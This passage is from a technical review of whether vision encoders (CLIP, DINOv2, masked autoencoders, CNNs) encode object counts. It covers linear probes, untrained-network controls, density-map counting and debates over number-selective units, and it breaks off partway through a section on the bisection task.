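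Radford and colleagues give a fairer answer to the question about captions because they ran their probe on dozens of encoders in the same way. Two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, a large set of photographs labelled by category, scored 40.0% and 38.4%, at least 17 points below the CLIP vision transformers. Among convolutional encoders, five versions of the self-supervised SimCLRv2 scored between 52.2% and 57.2%, and four versions of CLIP scored between 50.3% and 53.8%. Captions seem to have left more count information in the vectors than category labels did, though CLIP also trained on far more images. Any loss relative to self-supervision looks small.

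### Realigning CLIP's image encoder with DINOv2

If caption training does discard some count information, then pulling CLIP's image vectors towards those of a self-supervised model might restore it. This is roughly what Gong and colleagues tried with DINOv2, in an earlier version of the approach that Wang and colleagues combined with captions. They used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and no text, and left the text encoder frozen. For images x and y, with f the image encoder under training, f₀ its original version and g DINOv2, their loss is

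L = w·E[(k₁(f(x), f(y)) − k₂(g(x), g(y)))²] + E[‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖²]

The functions k₁ and k₂ measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by computing (γu·v + c)³ and rescaling the result so that every image has similarity 1 with itself. The first term makes two photographs about as similar for CLIP as they are for DINOv2. The second term keeps each vector close to its old position so that it still matches the same captions. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms.

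| CLIP encoder | Zero-shot before | Zero-shot after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 21.21% | 21.30% | 23.68% | 24.02% |
| ViT-L/14 | 19.43% | 21.11% | 41.25% | 49.67% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 20.05% | 20.90% | 53.07% | 55.32% |

Only one of the three encoders, ViT-L/14, improved much on CLEVR counting. Its probe accuracy rose by 8.4 points but its zero-shot accuracy rose by only 1.7, so matching images to number captions missed most of the extra information. The same encoder's probe accuracy also rose from 22.97% to 30.82% on distances in CLEVR scenes, and by four points on photographs of house numbers. Better spatial detail in general would explain all three gains. The realigned ViT-L/14 still scored below the 57.8% that Radford and colleagues got from the original on counting, so the procedure may have made existing information easier to extract instead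 of adding any.

Gong and colleagues also put the realigned encoders into the vision-language model LLaVA and tested it on TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs. With the language model unchanged, accuracy stayed at 60.39% for ViT-L/14 and fell from 61.45% to 61.25% for the 336-pixel version. When they fine-tuned the language model as well, the realigned ViT-L/14 scored 59.87% and the original 57.19%, both below the 60.39% they had reached with the language model unchanged. One likely reason is that LLaVA uses CLIP's patch tokens, whereas the realignment loss acts on the single vector that summarizes the image.

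### Counting with density maps

CounTX, the counter from *Open-world Text-specified Object Counting*, also builds on patch tokens and discards the class token. It is trained to predict a density map. To make the map, the researchers start with an image of zeros, put a 1 at the centre of each object, and blur each 1 into a small blob whose values still sum to 1. The map for an image of five apples therefore sums to 5.

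CounTX learns to produce such a map from the patch tokens and a text vector for the kind of object. A small decoder combines the two and enlarges the 14 × 14 patch grid to the size of the image, and the loss is the squared error at each pixel. Because nearly all the target pixels are close to zero, a blank map would have a low error, so the researchers multiplied the targets by 60 to penalize blank maps more heavily. Ordinary addition outside the network then turns the map into a count, as taking the mean did in the invented example with 196 patches.

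This is harder than measuring area, because an object must contribute 1 in total whether it covers one patch or four. The patch tokens and decoder together have to locate the objects and the boundaries between them, but no vector in the system has to represent the total. For an image wider than it is tall, CounTX moves a square window across the image, processes each position separately and averages the maps where the windows overlap. The encoder never receives the whole of such an image at once, so it can't represent the full count.

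The range of counts fits this account. CounTX trained on FSC-147, a collection of 6,135 photographs with between 7 and 3,731 objects each and an average of 56. Its map for a CountBench picture of two men summed to almost exactly 2, although no training image had so few objects. A system that adds up blobs can do this because it handles two objects the same way as seven, whereas a classifier with one output per count could not have learned to answer "two" from the training images.

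To compare encoders, the researchers froze several in turn and trained only the rest of the counter. For this test they replaced the text with three visual exemplars, which are boxes around sample objects in the image. The errors on FSC-147 were as follows:

| Frozen image encoder | Grid of image vectors | MAE, validation | MAE, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounTR's self-supervised encoder | 24 × 24 | 15.53 | 14.93 |
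| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 24 × 24 | 27.35 | 22.72 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 26.37 | 24.96 |
| CLIP RN50x16 (convolutional) | 12 × 12 | 32.84 | 26.96 |

CounTR, an earlier counter whose encoder learned by reconstructing hidden patches, outperforms CLIP. The CounTX researchers say this is consistent with the view that caption training loses spatial detail. But CounTR may also have benefited from doing part of its reconstruction training on FSC-147 itself, which made its encoder familiar with this type of picture. A model trained the same way on other photographs would make a better comparison.

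Frozen CLIP encoders did much worse with text in place of exemplars. The test error was 37.37 with both encoders frozen, 37.61 with only the text encoder tuned, and 15.88 with only the image encoder tuned. With exemplars, a frozen encoder of the same type, ViT-B/16, had an error of only 24.96, though the training procedure was somewhat different. This suggests that CLIP's patch tokens contain a fair amount of information about where similar objects are, and that a text vector is a poor way to select those objects. CLIP's training compares captions only with the class token, so nothing directly trains the final patch tokens to match words.

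Some of CounTX's mistakes also point to localisation. It often counts each lens of a pair of sunglasses, or each wing of a butterfly, as a separate object, so its totals for such pictures are nearly double the true ones. The addition is correct in these cases, but the system is wrong about what makes up one object.

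## Counting probes on four vision transformers, with untrained networks as controls

The CLEVR probe scores are hard to interpret because different papers fitted their probes differently and the comparison of self-supervised encoders had no untrained baseline. *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)* (Aota, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by fitting the same kind of regressor to four pretrained ViTs and to untrained copies, using plain images of discs and polygons. The pretrained networks gave fairly accurate counts on most tasks, but on several tasks the untrained networks did as well or better, apparently because those tasks could be solved by measuring area.

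All four models have twelve blocks, each with one attention step and one MLP, and they keep a vector of 768 numbers per patch.

| Model | Training task | Grid of patches |
|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Assign photographs to labelled categories | 14 × 14 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 14 × 14 |
| DINOv2 | Give different views of one image similar vectors, without labels | 37 × 37 |
| Masked autoencoder | Reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches | 14 × 14 |

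Aota and colleagues list AugReg as self-supervised, but the identifier they give for its weights belongs to a model trained on ImageNet's category labels.

For each image, the input to the regressor was a vector x, the average of the patch tokens after a given block, excluding the class token. The regressor had one hidden layer of 128 units and predicted the count as w·φ(Wx + b) + c, where φ is a simple nonlinear function and W, b, w and c are learned in training. Each of the twelve blocks had its own regressor, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images per task. The control used the same architecture with random weights and a newly trained regressor, so it measures how accurately the count can be predicted without anything the encoder learned.

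These results show what is in the patch tokens. They can't directly explain how CLIP chooses captions, because they don't involve the class token. The errors below are mean absolute errors at the best of the twelve blocks. Choosing that block on the test images makes every network, including the untrained ones, look slightly better than it is.

### Discs of one size

The simplest task was to count white discs of a single size on a black canvas of 512 by 512 pixels. The discs did not overlap, and the target number was between 0 and 50. Always answering 25 would give an average error of about 12.7.

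| Disc radius in pixels | AugReg | CLIP | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder | The four untrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 11.90–12.14 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.20–0.49 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.09–0.22 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03–0.06 |

Each untrained network beat its pretrained version at every radius except the smallest. The untrained networks did barely better than a constant guess at radius 5.

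The area the discs cover explains both results. Even a network with random weights gives white and black patches different vectors, so each added disc shifts the average over patches, as in the invented example with 196 patches. But a disc of radius 5 covers 0.03% of the canvas, a hundredth of what a disc of radius 50 covers, so it shifts the average correspondingly less.

DINOv2's untrained copy is a check on this explanation, because it receives a larger version of the image and cuts it into smaller patches. A disc of radius 5 fills about 41% of one of its patches, and a disc of radius 15 fills about 53% of a patch in the other three networks. If difficulty depended on how much of a patch a disc fills, these errors would be similar, but they were 11.90 for DINOv2's copy and between 0.31 and 0.49 for the other three. The two cases differ in how much of the whole canvas a disc covers, which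 is nine times as much at radius 15.

The failure at radius 5 doesn't prove that the untrained vectors contain no count. At radius 15, the error of AugReg's untrained copy fell from 8.15 after the first block to 0.32 after the last, although none of those blocks had learned anything. The blocks may just have amplified an existing difference enough for the regressor to use. The pretrained networks do better with tiny discs, but that may be because they are better at detecting small things, not at counting them.

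The radius-50 results are also less impressive than they look. If no more discs would fit, the program stopped and recorded how many discs it had drawn. At most about twenty discs of this size fit, so more than half of these images must be full.

Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, found a related shortcut in the patch grid. They trained small ViTs to count one to ten black discs of radius 7 on a white background, with patches 16 pixels wide. When each disc lay at the centre of its own patch, a linear readout reached 100% accuracy after one pass through the training data. It took nine passes when the discs were placed at random, and fourteen when each disc straddled the edge between two patches. In the centred images, the number of discs equals the number of occupied patches, so the network can count them perfectly without identifying which patches belong to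 the same object.

### Counting by size, shape and colour

Aota and colleagues then mixed two kinds of object in each image and had the probes predict the number of one kind, or of both together. One set of images had discs with radii of 20 and 25 pixels, up to 50 of each. Another had squares and hexagons of equal area, up to 30 of each. The third had red and blue discs, all with a radius of 20 pixels, up to 50 of each.

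The last column of the table shows how well a regressor could do on these tasks from the total covered area alone. Suppose an image contains a small discs and b large ones. A small disc has 0.64 times the area of a large one, so the total area equals that of 0.64a + b large discs. If that comes to 50, the image could contain anything from no small discs and 50 large ones to 50 small discs and 18 large ones. The best estimate is then 25 for a and 34 for b, with average errors of 12.5 and 8. Averaging over all possible images gives the values in the table. The calculation ignores the few images that ran out of room, and it assumes that the regressor measures area well but not to the exact pixel.

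| What to count | AugReg | CLIP | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder | Untrained copies | Total area only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius-20 discs | 4.22 | 8.69 | 4.80 | 1.50 | 9.67–10.78 | 10.0 |
| Radius-25 discs | 2.96 | 6.32 | 3.32 | 1.24 | 5.84–6.60 | 6.4 |
| Discs of both sizes | 2.28 | 2.91 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 3.58–3.94 | 3.6 |
| Squares | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 5.02–5.09 | 5.2 |
| Hexagons | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 5.08–5.12 | 5.2 |
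| Squares and hexagons | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.08–0.23 | 0 |
| Red discs | 1.20 | 2.41 | 6.03 | 0.74 | 0.73–1.31 | 8.5 |
| Blue discs | 1.08 | 1.99 | 6.32 | 0.64 | 0.82–1.11 | 8.5 |
| Red and blue discs | 1.58 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 0.75 | 1.29–2.36 | 0 |

For discs of two sizes and for polygons, the untrained networks' errors are close to the calculated ones. This is strong evidence that the regressor relied on area and little else. Relying on area also explains why the untrained networks were nearly perfect at counting squares and hexagons together but could not count each shape separately. All the polygons have the same area, so total area determines how many polygons there are but not how many are squares.

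The pretrained networks' success with squares and hexagons is therefore the clearest result in the table. All four reduced the error from about 5 to below 1. In CLIP, the error for squares was still 4.76 after the third block but fell to 1.09 by the sixth, so training seems to have given the blocks in between something that helps with counting. These blocks need not pick out whole squares, because a square has four right angles and a hexagon has none. If some patch tokens responded to right angles, their average would rise with the number of squares, and a regressor could get the count without any token representing a complete object.

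Counting discs by size also requires more than their total area, and the masked autoencoder did by far the best at it. AugReg and DINOv2 also clearly beat their controls, though they were still wrong by three to five discs on average. But the total length of the discs' outlines, which is 2π(20*a* + 25*b*) for *a* small and *b* large discs, determines both numbers exactly when combined with the total area. The regressor may therefore have combined these two measurements of the whole image.

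CLIP was nearly as good as the other models at counting squares among hexagons, but Aota and colleagues judged it no better than random weights at counting discs of one size among discs of another. CLIP's errors were 8.69 for the small discs and 6.32 for the large ones, compared with 9.77 and 6.14 for its untrained copy. One plausible reason is that captions often name an object's kind but seldom its size in the image. A dog is still "a dog" when it stands twice as far from the camera, so CLIP's training may encourage it to treat different sizes alike.

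Probes on CLIP were worse at counting discs of one colour than probes on its untrained copy. CLIP's best error for red discs was 2.41, against 1.00 for the untrained copy, and its error after the sixth block was 6.96. DINOv2 did even worse. In its middle blocks, the errors for red and for blue discs were mostly between 8 and 9, about what a probe would get from total area without any information about colour.

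The untrained networks did well on colour because the linear map that turns pixels into patch tokens preserves much of the average colour even when its weights are random. The discs are all the same size, so the number of red discs is proportional to the amount of red in the image. This colour-selective counting task therefore mostly tests whether an encoder preserves average colour. Only the masked autoencoder beat its untrained copy on both colours, and the differences were small (0.74 against 0.79 for red, and 0.64 against 0.82 for blue).

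### A regressor with 1,024 hidden units

A poor score may be due to the regressor rather than the encoder, so Aota and colleagues repeated the size and colour tasks with 1,024 hidden units in the regressor instead of 128.

| What to count | Hidden units | AugReg | CLIP | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder | Untrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius-20 discs | 128 | 4.22 | 8.69 | 4.80 | 1.50 | 9.67–10.78 |
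| Radius-20 discs | 1,024 | 1.79 | 4.47 | 3.34 | 1.16 | 6.79–9.66 |
| Red discs | 128 | 1.20 | 2.41 | 6.03 | 0.74 | 0.73–1.31 |
| Red discs | 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.68–1.31 |

With the larger regressor, CLIP was clearly better than its untrained copy at counting small discs, with an error of 4.47 against 7.13. Its patch tokens therefore contain information about size that the smaller regressor did not extract. On red discs, CLIP's error was close to its untrained copy's error of 0.90.

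Aota and colleagues conclude that certain intermediate layers contain the information needed for size-selective counting, but in a more nonlinear form than in the masked autoencoder or in ResNet-50, the convolutional network they used for most of their experiments. If they are right, no single direction in CLIP's pooled tokens encodes the number of small discs. A regressor with 128 hidden units can reproduce any linear readout very closely, so training should have found a clean linear direction if there were one.

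However, training may not have found it even if it was there. After DINOv2's first block, the error for red discs was 9.09 with 128 hidden units and 0.66 with 1,024. The smaller regressor probably did not learn to use the colour information in the time available because that information was weak compared with other variation in the vectors. It would be surprising if the first block had already turned average colour into a complicated nonlinear code. Disc size in CLIP could also have been present but too weak for the regressor to learn to use in the time available. The transformer results do not include an ordinary least-squares fit, which would help to settle this because it finds the best linear readout on the training images directly, however small the relevant differences are.

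The untrained networks also improved on small discs, with errors as low as 6.79, well below the 10.0 achievable from total area alone. Their vectors must therefore contain another cue that doesn't come from training, perhaps outline length. A larger regressor makes better use of such cues in any encoder, so it needs its own control.

### The masked autoencoder's lead

The masked autoencoder had the lowest error of the four pretrained models on every task in the tables so far. AugReg was usually second, though DINOv2 beat it on large discs of a single size. DINOv2 was much better than CLIP at counting by size, but much worse at counting by colour with the smaller regressor.

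Encoders trained to reconstruct hidden patches also did best in the I-JEPA comparison on CLEVR and among the frozen encoders tested in CounTX. To fill in missing pixels, a network has to encode colours, edges and positions, and a regressor needs the same information to estimate the number of objects.

The ranking is weak evidence about training tasks in general, because there is only one model per task and the models were trained on different image collections. It is also unclear how much the ranking reflects the models' representation of number, because a model can do well on the colour task just by preserving more pixel information.

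### Backgrounds, layouts and photographs

On a black background, anything that isn't black must belong to an object. Aota and colleagues removed this cue by drawing coloured discs over other backgrounds. In one condition, all images had the same background. In another, each had a randomly chosen natural image as its background, in both training and testing.

| Background | AugReg | CLIP | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder | Untrained copies |
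|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.30 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 2.21–4.81 |
| Same for all images | 1.93 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.64 | 4.19–5.06 |
| Random natural image | 2.87 | 3.02 | 3.04 | 2.59 | 12.34–12.68 |

With random backgrounds, the untrained networks did no better than a constant guess, while all four pretrained networks, including CLIP, were wrong by only about three discs. Together with the polygon results, this is the best evidence that training contributes to these counts, because a network must distinguish the discs from the background. But if the discs were all about the same size, the area they cover would again be enough to estimate the count, so the network would not need to separate one disc from the next.

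The best results mostly came from the middle blocks. For AugReg, the error with random backgrounds rose from 2.87 after the sixth block to 4.69 after the last. Probing only an encoder's final output could therefore underestimate how much information about object counts the earlier blocks contain.

The remaining tests used only ResNet-50. In one, Aota and colleagues trained a regressor to count hexagons among squares, with all the shapes spread evenly over the canvas. They then tested it on images with the shapes bunched near the centre. At the network's third stage, which gave the best counts, the error rose from 0.78 to 1.03. Training on bunched shapes and testing on evenly spread ones gave an error of 1.09. Bunching changes both the density of the shapes and the size of their convex hull, so the regressor evidently didn't depend heavily on either.

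They reduced these errors further by applying the regressor to small regions and adding up its outputs. With regions of 3 by 3 positions in the network's feature map, the error was 0.51 for the matched layouts and 0.61 and 0.65 for the mismatched ones. But the total then comes from the researchers' own addition, as it did with the density maps in CounTX.

For photographs, they again used ResNet-50 with regions of this size. They also plotted its vectors for 1,198 pictures of crowds with UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. The pictures were arranged roughly by the number of people, with examples containing 12, 109 and 3,138. However, in a photograph of three thousand people, the people are also smaller and more densely packed than in one of twelve, and the crowd fills much more of the image, among other differences. The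 arrangement could reflect any of these differences.

ResNet-50 is not a reliable guide to ViTs. Its untrained copy had an error of at least 11.67 on red and blue discs together, while the untrained ViTs had errors between 1.29 and 2.36. A pretrained ResNet therefore looks better against its control than a pretrained ViT does, even when the two pretrained networks have the same error.

Che and colleagues also found that a small convolutional network learned to count faster than a small ViT. They trained four-layer versions of each on images of one to ten coloured polygons and fitted a linear classifier to the frozen output after each training pass. The convolutional network reached 99% accuracy after 16 passes, while the ViT had reached only 75.2% after 30. In a separate comparison, the ViT scored 97.7% for one to three polygons and 80.6% for four to ten, although every count was equally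 common in training. Paiss and colleagues attributed their tuned CLIP's mistakes with larger numbers to a shortage of examples, but this result shows that the same pattern can occur without one.

Softmax compression would also produce a gap between small and large counts, but Che and colleagues give evidence for another contributing cause. Adding a branch with overlapping 3 × 3 filters, which combine information across patch boundaries, shrank the gap from 17.0 points to 0.1. With 1 × 1 filters, which process each position separately, the gap was still 12.9 points. The ViT may therefore have had trouble putting together objects that the patch grid had split.

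### From a decoded count to a count feature

Aota and colleagues conclude that pretrained features "inherently encode object count information". This is reasonable if it means that a regressor can decode the count, at least for polygons and for discs on varied backgrounds. But successful decoding doesn't establish that there is a count feature, because the regressor can compute a count from vectors that contain only other quantities.

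For example, suppose the average patch vector contains only the total area A of some equal discs and the total length L of their outlines. For n discs of radius r, A = πr²n and L = 2πrn, so L²/(4πA) = n. A nonlinear regressor could learn this formula and return the right count for discs of any radius, even though no direction in the vector varies with number independently of size. The regressor with 128 hidden units has about 98,600 adjustable parameters, which is plenty for learning this formula.

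The single-size disc task did not require the formula, because each radius had its own training and test images. A better test, which was not run on any of the four ViTs, would be to fit the regressor on one radius and apply it to another. A regressor that relied only on area would then give the wrong number.

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a network represents number separately from another quantity. They compared untrained and pretrained versions of twelve networks, including ViT-B/16, on images of black and white dots. The images varied in the number of dots and the proportion that were white. Three sets of images controlled dot size, total area or the extent of the array. Untrained networks also contain number-tuned units, so finding such units in a pretrained network would not have shown what training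 adds.

A linear classifier on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, judged which of two arrays had more dots about equally well whether the network was untrained (84.5% correct) or pretrained (85.4%). Pretraining made a larger difference when the classifier had to choose the array with the higher proportion of white dots even though the other array had more white dots. On that task, accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, about the same as guessing, and 60.6% with the pretrained one.

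To find out why, Cho and colleagues identified the main directions in which each network's vectors changed with number, and did the same for proportion. They then measured the smallest angle between the two sets of directions, which is 0 degrees if the sets share a direction and 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. Pretraining increased this angle in all twelve networks. It also reduced the overlap between the vectors for different combinations of number and proportion.

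They then edited the vectors of the pretrained networks to change one of these properties at a time. When they increased the overlap, linear classifiers became less accurate. When they reduced the angle by up to 15 degrees, accuracy hardly changed, but removing the directions for one quantity did more damage to the readout of the other. A probe can therefore decode number about as accurately from a network in which number is more entangled with another quantity. In the four ViTs, number could likewise be entangled with covered area even though the counting error is low.

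## Number-tuned units and tests borrowed from animal research

A regressor combines hundreds of values, so its success doesn't show whether any single unit in a network follows the number of objects. Neuroscientists recording individual neurons in monkeys and crows have found some that respond most to a particular number of dots, such as four, and progressively less to numbers further from it. Several groups have looked for similar number-tuned units in artificial networks, and others have given networks the counting tasks that psychologists use with pigeons and children.

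### How to find a number-tuned unit

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for number-tuned units in a convolutional network they had trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. The last layer before the network's classifier applies 768 filters at each position in a 7 × 7 grid. They treated each filter at each position as a unit, for a total of 37,632.

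The test images contained 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots, making 16 numbers in all. They came in three sets:

- In the standard set, the dots varied in size and spacing.
- In the first control set, total dot area and dot density were the same for every number.
- In the second control set, the items had various shapes, and their convex hull was the same for every number above four.

With seven images for each combination of number and set, there were 336 images. Nasr and colleagues then ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit. This method treats a unit's response to an image as a sum:

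response = average + effect of number + effect of stimulus set + interaction + variation between similar images

The interaction term is large when number affects the unit's response differently in different stimulus sets. For each of the three effects, the ANOVA gives a p-value, which is the probability of an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero. A unit counted as number-selective if p was below 0.01 for number and above 0.01 for both stimulus set and interaction. A unit that responds to total dot area should fail this test, because its response does not change with number in the first control set.

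Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Nasr and colleagues plotted each selective unit's average response against the number of dots to get its tuning curve, which peaks at the unit's preferred numerosity. Of these units, 78% preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6. The curves looked much like those of neurons in monkeys.

The tuning curves were wider for larger preferred numbers, but had about the same width on a logarithmic scale. Humans and animals similarly distinguish 2 from 4 more easily than 22 from 24. This network has no attention layers, so a compressed code for larger numbers is not by itself evidence of softmax attention.

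To test whether the selective units were informative as a group, Nasr and colleagues trained a small added network to judge, from the units' responses, whether two images had the same number of dots. The network was right on 81% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Such units can arise without training on photographs. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet and still found number tuning. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, used images with zero to four dots and found that 16.91% of units were selective before training and 10.47% after. The untrained units had much noisier tuning curves, and more of them preferred the smallest or largest number.

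### Why selective units disappear with more images

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) argued that the selective units were a product of using too few images. They repeated the ANOVA with between 5 and 100 images for each combination of number and stimulus set. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with seven images to about 2% with 20 and zero with 80. In a network with random weights, 12.8% of units were selective with seven images, and that share also fell rapidly as they added images.

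Zhang and Wu also questioned the resemblance to monkey neurons, because the untrained network gave similar tuning curves. Part of the resemblance comes from how researchers average the responses. They group units by the number that produced their highest response and then average each group, so every averaged curve peaks at its group's number. Random noise would also produce that peak, but not the gradual decline on either side.

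The number of selective units probably drops to zero because almost every unit is at least slightly sensitive to the size, density or shape of the dots, and a larger sample reveals this. Chance doesn't fully explain the drop. If the units responded only to noise, about 1% of them would pass the test for number at any sample size, and nearly all of those would pass the other two tests. That would leave roughly 370 selective units even with 80 images per combination, yet Zhang and Wu found none.

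The definition of a selective unit makes this outcome likely, because it treats a failure to detect an effect of stimulus set as evidence that there is none. For example, a hypothetical unit might follow number strongly but have an average response that is higher in one control set and lower in another, each by a tenth of the standard deviation of its responses to similar images. With 16 numbers and three sets, the ANOVA would detect this difference about 9% of the time with seven images per combination of number and set, 37% with 20 and 98% with 80. The same unit would therefore nearly always count as number-selective in the smallest study and almost never in the largest.

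Zhang and Wu's result therefore shows that the network has few or no units that respond to number and are completely unaffected by everything else. It leaves open whether some units respond mainly to number. To find out, one could compare how much of a unit's variation comes from number and how much from the other properties. Unlike a p-value, that comparison does not systematically change as the sample grows.

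Nasr and Nieder's figure of 10.47% seems to conflict with Zhang and Wu's curve. It came from 600 images, or 40 per combination, and Zhang and Wu found fewer than 2% of units to be selective at that sample size. However, the two tests differ in two relevant ways. Nasr and Nieder added random noise to the outputs of the convolutional units because an empty image would otherwise produce the same response every time, and this noise makes a small effect of stimulus set harder to detect. Their images with zero dots were also the same in all three sets, so a fifth of the combinations could not reveal sensitivity to dot size or shape.

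Nasr and Nieder also trained a classifier on the selective units to name the number of dots, and it was right 84.6% of the time. When they switched off the units tuned to zero dots by setting them to a constant 0, the classifier became worse at recognising empty images. Switching off the same number of other selective units did not have this effect. The tuned units are therefore useful to a classifier trained on them, but this doesn't show that the original network uses number, because its own task is to name objects.

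### How a network can count without selective units

Zhang and Wu's own paper contains evidence that counting does not require selective units. They trained a network of the same design on 9,600 dot images to classify them into the 16 numbers. It correctly classified 95.6% of new images of the same kind, and 68.4% of the units in its last convolutional layer were number-selective. Even with 100 images per combination, about 60% of the units were number-selective.

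They then tested the network on images with 50% more variation in dot size. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, and with 100 images per combination, no unit was selective. Zhang and Wu took this as evidence that the network had not learned an abstract concept of number, which is reasonable given how small the change to the images was. But accuracy was still far above the 6.25% expected from guessing, even though no unit met the definition of selective.

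Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, found a similar mismatch with more realistic images. They suspected that networks trained on photographs might represent number but fail to show it on plain dots, so they rendered scenes of everyday objects, such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts, on grey backgrounds. In one set, the objects shrank as their number grew, to keep the covered area constant. In a second set, object size did not depend on number. A third set contained ten kinds of object that the networks had not seen in training.

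They trained convolutional networks to recognise the objects, classify their number, or do both. They then looked for selective units using 16,000 test images, 1,000 for each number.

| Training task | Selective units out of 37,632 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number only | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

The number of selective units is evidently a poor guide to how well a network represents number. The network trained only on objects had the most selective units but was the worst at number. Brandes and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each layer, and this network's decoders did poorly at every layer. The networks trained on number did much better, with average F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) across the three image sets of 0.57 for number only and 0.59 for both tasks. They did worst on unfamiliar objects, so they generalised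 only in part.

Brandes and colleagues suggest that number is spread over many units. A simple invented case shows how this can work. Suppose the activity of unit A is the logarithm of the total area that the objects cover, and the activity of unit B is the logarithm of the area of one object. For n objects of equal size,

A − B = log(n × item area) − log(item area) = log n

Neither unit would pass the ANOVA with enough images. When object size is fixed, A rises with n and B stays the same. When total area is fixed, A stays the same and B falls. A linear readout that subtracts B from A gives log n in both cases, so the direction "A minus B" is a count feature even though neither unit is one on its own.

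Real networks contain units of roughly these kinds. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a network that learned to reconstruct images of up to 32 objects. Some of its units followed the number of objects and others followed their size. The number units' responses changed steadily in one direction as objects were added, rather than peaking at a preferred number. Researchers call this a summation code. Nasr and colleagues found few such units in their network (0.5% of the last layer). Without these and the summation units in the two layers before, accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81% to 77%, so summation is not the only way to build a number code.

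Networks trained only on objects may also have a distributed code for number. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger report in their 2024 preprint, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, that the activity patterns of such networks contain number information that generalises across different objects and photorealistic scenes. They did not find this generalisation in untrained networks. Brandes and colleagues report that decoding in this work improved when the number-selective units were left out.

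This seems to contradict the poor results of their own object-trained network. They point out that their own decoders had to choose among 16 numbers, mostly two apart, whereas Chapalain, Thirion and Eger used six widely spaced numbers. A coarse code could be enough for the easier task but not for the harder one.

### What counts as a unit in a vision transformer

None of these single-unit results comes from a transformer, so they are only indirect evidence about ViTs. The closest result for a ViT is from Cho and colleagues, who compared directions for number and proportion in several networks, including ViT-B/16. However, a direction can combine many units, and researchers looking for tuned units in a ViT would first have to decide what counts as a unit.

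Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, faced this problem when they studied orientation tuning, a unit's tendency to respond most to edges at a particular angle. They used three definitions of it.

| Unit | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | One of the numbers in the vector that the network keeps for each token | The choice of axes is arbitrary |
| MLP neuron | One value inside an MLP, after the nonlinear function | It may respond to several unrelated things |
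| Learned direction | A latent of a sparse autoencoder trained on the token vectors | It depends on how the autoencoder was trained |

The axes of the token vectors are arbitrary because rotating all the vectors and adjusting the weights to compensate would give a network with the same outputs. In the example with units A and B, a 45-degree rotation would turn "A minus B" into a single coordinate, apart from a constant factor. Only the rotated network would have a number-selective unit, although both networks compute the same thing. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

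Mohan and colleagues also used a better test for chance than a fixed p-value from an ANOVA. They showed each network stripes at 36 angles and five widths, and measured how strongly each unit favoured one angle. They then repeated the measurement many times with the angle labels shuffled. Because they scored each unit at its best stripe width, they also picked the best width for every shuffle. A unit counted as tuned only if its real score beat at least about 95% of the shuffled ones. They also compared an OpenCLIP encoder with its untrained version. Training increased the number of orientation-tuned MLP neurons in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deepest ones.

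Much of this method would work for number. Researchers could shuffle the number labels instead of the angles and again use an untrained copy to measure how much tuning comes from the architecture. But shuffling only tests whether a unit's response is related to number at all. A unit that responds to covered area would pass easily, so the test would still need control sets for size, area and layout.

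In the IRIS method, Mohan and colleagues average each unit's response over all patch tokens. This is harmless for a striped pattern, but with a set of objects it would make a neuron that merely detects objects look like one that follows number, as in the invented example with 196 patches. For CLIP, a more informative test would also examine the MLP neurons on the class token, because only that token is used in the comparison with captions.

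### The bisection task

Researchers can also test the whole network as they would test an animal. In the bisection task, an animal learns one response for small numbers and another for large ones, and the experimenter then tests it on the numbers in between. Pigeons, for example, have learned to peck on one side for one or two shapes and on the other for six or seven. In both animals and humans, the share of large-number responses usually follows an S-shaped curve as the number of shapes increases.

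Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this task to four networks: ResNet-50, ViT-B, a small feed-forward network and Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to local regions and merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. All four started from random weights, so the experiment tests what each architecture learns from a small number of images, not what a pretrained encoder contains. For each type of image, the networks trained on 400 pictures of 1, 2, 6 or 7 circles labelled "few" or "many".

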